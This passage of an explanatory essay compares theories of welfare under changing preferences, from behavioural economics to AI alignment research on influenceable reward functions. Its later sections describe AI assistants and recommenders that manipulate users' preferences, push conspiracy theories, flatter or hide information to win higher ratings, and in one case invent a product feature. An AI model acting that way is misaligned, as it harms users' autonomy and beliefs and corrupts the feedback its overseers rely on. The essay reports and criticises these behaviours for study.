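Infante and colleagues do accept that some choices are mistakes, such as when a household pays more than it needs to for the same electricity. Daniel Hausman thinks we can say something similar about Joe if he cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges. DesRoches, in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, recounts the reply that Joe also values small pleasures and thinks life should have some room for spontaneity. Joe notices his waistline in front of the mirror and the cake in the cafeteria, and someone would have to show that the mirror is the better place to decide whether to eat it.

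If Nora has no hidden ranking either, the caterer needs another standard. Sugden proposes judging people's opportunities, so that a person is better off whenever she gains options and loses none. By that standard, the caterer should put both snacks on the trolley. This fits badly with Toussaert's experiment, in which the most common ranking put having no access to a tempting story above having a free choice. A defender of Sugden can reply that being able to ask the caterer to leave the chocolate in the kitchen is also an opportunity. But then the caterer must decide what to do if Nora changes her mind on Friday.

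### Counting only what she never contradicts

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to do without a hidden ranking. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), they count x as better than y for someone only if

she never chooses y when x is available.

If Nora never takes a stale cracker when fruit or chocolate is available, then under the rule both are better for her than the cracker. The rule doesn't rank fruit against chocolate, because she has chosen each over the other.

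The drawback of this caution is that the rule tends to rank fewer options as the record grows, because more observations can only add contradictions. If someone takes chocolate on 99 Fridays and fruit on one, the rule doesn't rank either above the other. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow the observer to remove suspect choices, such as those a person made when she couldn't process information properly or carry out what she intended.

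For Nora, the result then depends on which choice the observer removes. If he thinks the sight of chocolate overrode her intentions, he removes Friday's choice and concludes that fruit is better. If he thinks a large lunch on Monday kept her from imagining Friday's hunger, he removes Monday's order and concludes that chocolate is better. Projection bias makes the second explanation as reasonable as the first.

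Sugden has criticised this approach too. As Thoma understands his challenge, the rule needs a justification. If people's choices depend on context, why should their welfare depend only on the choices that stay the same across contexts? Treating stable choices as the authentic ones seems to bring back the idea of an inner rational agent.

Thoma answers that a person's interests lie in her desires about features of the options, such as health and pleasure, even if she hasn't ranked the options themselves. Suppose fruit scores 3 for health and 1 for pleasure, while chocolate scores 1 and 2. Fruit is better for Nora if she gives health more than a third of the total weight, and chocolate is better if she gives it less. Her desires may not be precise enough to fix the weight, in which case Monday's order and Friday's swap are both reasonable ways of balancing them. A cracker that scores half a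 point on each is worse than either at any weight. So a choice that Nora never reverses is evidence that one option serves her desires better however she balances them. If she does reverse a choice, there may be no fact about which option is better.

Thoma also accepts a narrow test for mistakes, which Bernheim proposed later. The observer may set a choice aside if the person misunderstood her options despite having the right information, and would otherwise have chosen something else. For example, if Nora has a nut allergy and chooses a bar because she misread the label, her choice doesn't count, but it does count if she read the label correctly and couldn't resist.

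Even this test allows mild paternalism, as Thoma recognises. An observer who defers to Nora when she is wrong about what is good for her may have no better reason to overrule her when she is wrong about how to get it. In the label case, the caterer can avoid much of this difficulty by pointing to the word "nuts" and letting her choose again.

### What gives a plan authority?

Neither Bernheim and Rangel nor Thoma gives Monday's order extra weight for being part of a plan, but Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, thought plans deserve some. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that a plan is useful only if the planner doesn't reopen it every time her inclinations change, because otherwise neither she nor anyone else can rely on it. In later work on temptation, he suggested that someone has reason to stick to a plan if she would be glad afterwards she had, and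 sorry if she hadn't.

Edward McClennen, another philosopher, defended what he called resolute choice. DesRoches applies it to Joe, who wants to eat healthily but knows that the cafeteria will tempt him. A myopic Joe plans to take fruit and then takes cake. A sophisticated Joe foresees this and drinks a litre of water before lunch to dull his craving. A resolute Joe takes the fruit, as planned. Both before lunch and at the counter, Joe would rather have fruit without the water than fruit with it, so being resolute leaves him better off than being sophisticated.

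One objection is that once Joe is at the counter, he would rather have cake without the water. He has already avoided the discomfort, so why should he now take the fruit? McClennen answers that a person who always reasons this way can't have the benefits of resolve, because he has to protect himself from his own later choices. Philosophers still dispute whether the benefits of resolve give someone a reason to act resolutely once temptation arrives, and DesRoches sets that dispute aside.

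DesRoches gives authority only to plans that rest on a value commitment, which is a stable attachment that a person feels, acts on and believes she has good reasons for. Nora's order expresses what DesRoches calls a values-based preference if she has cared about her health for years and orders fruit for that reason, but not if she ticked "fruit" because a colleague was looking.

A commitment to health also doesn't settle every choice, because one bar of chocolate after a missed lunch may be compatible with a healthy diet. If Nora's plan already allowed for chocolate when a meeting runs long, she is following the plan when she takes it. And even if Nora has a good reason to keep to her plan, the caterer doesn't necessarily have a reason to enforce it. DesRoches claims only that following such a plan is evidence that someone is better off.

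### Asking her afterwards

In *Which choices merit deference?*, Ferreira discusses almost the same case as Nora's. A woman chooses an apple a week in advance, then takes a Snickers bar when the time comes. Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule doesn't rank the two. A rule that counts only carefully deliberated choices favours the apple, if we assume that people deliberate better in advance. Ferreira would ask the woman which choice she would now want to repeat. If she says she would want to choose the Snickers in both situations, only the second choice is "confirmed", and the Snickers is better for her by her own judgement.

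Asking people what they would want themselves to choose can reveal preferences that their choices don't. Ferreira cites a survey in which people considered hypothetical dilemmas, such as choosing between a job that allows more sleep and one that pays more. In 28 per cent of 7,302 pairs of answers, what people thought they would choose differed from what they would want themselves to choose.

Ferreira's test is particularly useful when people change their minds. Someone who used to order pork chops may now order a vegetable roast because she has come to care about animal suffering. Her old orders contradict her new ones, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't rank the two dishes, whereas Ferreira's test follows her present values. The test can also cast doubt on consistent behaviour. If someone smokes at every opportunity but wishes she would stop, Bernheim and Rangel's rule counts smoking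 as better for her. Ferreira would withhold judgement, and would offer her help to quit without banning cigarettes.

People's answers can mislead too. In one of Ferreira's examples, a woman who loved a theatre matinee last Wednesday says she wouldn't want to go again today because she has a hangover. A friend who thinks she means matinees in general will wrongly leave her out next week. Ferreira proposes asking people about the right date and under good conditions, with relevant information and a reminder of later consequences. This would also help with Bob, the smoker in denial about the risks, who might otherwise say he wants every cigarette.

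Here is how the views apply to two of the explanations for Nora's swap:

| What counts | She lapsed and regrets the chocolate | She was unexpectedly hungry and is glad she took it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully informed preferences | Fruit, if careful thought supports her regret | Chocolate |
| Uncontradicted choices, with none removed | No ranking | No ranking |
| Opportunities | Both snacks on the trolley | Both snacks on the trolley |
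| Plans that rest on a value commitment | Fruit, if that is why she ordered it | Fruit, unless the plan allowed for hunger |
| Confirmed choices | Fruit | Chocolate |

Harsanyi's and Ferreira's standards agree in both columns, but they can disagree in other cases. Suppose Nora is glad of the chocolate only because she falsely believes it prevents colds. She might prefer fruit if she knew the facts, but if simply asked, she would confirm the chocolate. Ferreira's stricter version, which gives her the facts first, would reduce the disagreement.

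Asking Nora afterwards means judging by the preferences she has by then. That is reasonable if she has learned something or thought more carefully, but less reassuring if someone else has been trying to change her tastes in the meantime.

### Choices that change the chooser

Nora at least knows what chocolate is like. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices can't be judged in advance this way. Her best-known example is having a first child, which teaches a parent something she couldn't have learned any other way and may also change what she cares about most. Someone with projection bias could in principle correct her forecast, but on Paul's view a person deciding whether to have a child can't imagine the outcome well enough to give it a value.

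One response is that if most parents like her are glad they had children, she has evidence about how she would feel. Paul replies that if she relied on this evidence alone, she would be deciding one of the most personal questions in her life as an outsider would. Paul suggests that people can instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew treats the unknown value of an outcome as another uncertainty to estimate from evidence. To settle whose values count when the choice changes them, he proposes a weighted average of the values that a person's past, present and future selves would assign to the outcome.

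Suppose Nora is thinking of emigrating. She now rates staying at 7 and emigrating at 3. If she stays, she will still rate staying at 7. If she goes, she will come to rate her new life at 9. With weight w on her future self and the rest on her present self, the values are

- staying: (1 − w) × 7 + w × 7 = 7
- emigrating: (1 − w) × 3 + w × 9 = 3 + 6w.

She should go if w is above two thirds. Pettigrew doesn't think rationality requires a single set of weights, so two people in her position could reasonably decide differently.

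The calculation also needs a common scale for Nora's present and future preferences. Doubling every number assigned to her future self's preferences would leave that self's ranking unchanged but make emigrating look much better. An observer could try to fix the scale with something whose value to her hasn't changed, perhaps freedom from pain, just as Köszegi and Rabin used money to compare different states. Finding such a thing would be hard if moving abroad changed nearly everything she cared about.

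### When the assistant changes what people want

AI assistants and recommendation systems can influence people's preferences over thousands of interactions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that resembles Nora's. A woman with health problems tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore this and order fast food. Besides refusing or complying, an assistant trained to maximise her satisfaction could soothe her worries about her health until she is happy to eat badly. She would then be satisfied and approve of what the assistant did, but her earlier self would have been horrified.

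To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the usual model of reinforcement learning. They add a variable θ for everything about the person that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. An action *a* can change both the state of the world and θ:

(s, θ) → (s′, θ′), with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The same action can now get different scores, Rθ(s, a), depending on which θ is used. If no course of action is best under every θ the person could reach, the model doesn't determine what the system should do.

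In their main example, a recommendation system can expose a user to conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first he would score each exposure at −100. After one exposure he becomes a believer and scores further ones at 100. Suppose that doing nothing always scores 0 and that the system runs for ten days. The totals for exposing him every day are:

- judged each day by the preferences he has that day: −100 + 9 × 100 = 800
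- judged throughout by his final preferences: 10 × 100 = 1,000
- judged throughout by his initial preferences: 10 × (−100) = −1,000.

Only his initial preferences favour leaving him alone. But if he was a believer when the system learned them, following his initial preferences would mean keeping him a believer and winning him back if he ever has doubts.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Most of them add up scores over time and differ in which preferences judge each step:

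| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step, θₜ | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start, θ₀ | Can lock in old preferences, or make her miserable for their sake |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would probably have had at that step without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on them, and can still influence her |
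| Constrained real-time reward | θₜ, but her preferences must develop as they would have without the system | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | θₜ, looking only one step ahead | Can reward clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One chosen set, θ* | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could reach must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

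ParetoUD also requires that no other acceptable policy is better by one set of preferences without being worse by another. It guarantees that none of the person's possible selves would prefer the system to have done nothing. In the conspiracy example, this rules out every exposure, because the user's original self objects.

A system judged by someone's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he becomes one, he will hate it. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to write and then keeps him writing, even though he loses 10 units per step as measured by his new preferences.

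Carroll and colleagues compare the real-time reward objective to recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time, and the final reward objective to the usual training of chatbots, in which people judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then earn higher ratings by flattering the reader or hiding information, which is consistent with the experiments on ratings given before and after an outcome. Training on feedback given in hindsight removes some of the reward for false promises, but it doesn't protect people whose standards the system has changed.

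Designers also can't solve the problem just by adjusting how far ahead a system plans. The conspiracy strategy loses 100 on the first exposure but gains 100 over three days, so a system that plans only one day ahead has no reason to use it. But a short horizon also makes the system more likely to choose clickbait, because it doesn't account for the trust it will lose later. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

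These examples are deliberately simple and assume that the system knows exactly how people's preferences change. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Whether a result looks like a failure also depends on the story we attach to the numbers. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a child dislikes at first and later loves, the same calculation describes something many parents would approve of. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or make a moral judgement about which influence is acceptable.

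### Which influence is acceptable?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that the problem starts with treating preferences as what AI should serve. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and change them by learning, reflecting, getting used to having few options, and sometimes deliberately, for example by practising an art in order to appreciate it. Harsanyi's proposal to serve informed preferences handles changes from learning well but only partly solves the others.

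Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward function may be good enough for a narrow task such as buying groceries. For an assistant that helps someone over many years, they propose the standard of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. But those people may disagree about the cases that matter, such as whether a good assistant hands Nora the chocolate. Defining the role more precisely can help. A caterer may follow her standing instructions but should not try to reform her diet, though she might hire a dietician to do that.

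Some people would rather AI systems didn't try to influence them at all. In the survey behind *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to sway users, making this the most disliked trait. They wanted to make their own decisions or wanted the AI to be impartial.

Complete neutrality isn't available, according to *Constructive Alignment*, because any system that selects and presents information affects what people come to want. The paper also criticises ParetoUD, since inaction always passes its test and may often be all that does. It proposes that a system should try to improve a person's well-being within five limits on how it changes her:

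- Inner coherence: it shouldn't set her immediate wants too strongly against her longer-term commitments and values.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, she shouldn't seriously object to how things went.
- Bounded influence: it shouldn't change her preferences too much or too fast, compared with a baseline such as minimal intervention or, for a teaching system, a human tutor.
- Epistemic integrity: it shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
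- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly supports emphasizing the freedom to refuse and to revise one's aims, arguing that satisfying a preference the system has induced is not the same as flourishing.

These limits would rule out some of the worst cases. The shopping chatbot that invented an 8K television breaks the rule on accurate beliefs, even if its customer is pleased at first. The recommendation system that turns a user into a conspiracy theorist in a day would break the rule on speed, and probably the one on beliefs too.

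The formula for bounded influence is less protective than it looks. It limits the total

Σₜ d(E[θₜ with the system], E[θₜ with the baseline]) ≤ B,

where E is an average over what might happen, d is a measure of distance and B is the permitted total. Suppose a user's political views lie on a scale from −1 to 1 and would stay at 0 under the baseline. A system that is equally likely to push him to either extreme leaves the average at 0, so the formula registers no influence at all. Measuring how far each possible future departs from the baseline, before averaging, would close this gap.

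*Constructive Alignment* leaves designers to choose the size of B, the baseline, and the other tolerances, and acknowledges that these choices are partly moral. Minimal intervention is a poor baseline when someone's preferences come from addiction or discrimination, because the person may need help to change them.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as Ferreira's question and the final-reward objective, since it relies on the preferences the person ends up with. The other limits are supposed to compensate for this, but they may not if the tolerances are generous. A snack program could add a little more chocolate to Nora's options each month without ever telling her anything false or removing the fruit. After a year she might take chocolate every Friday and sincerely approve of the change.
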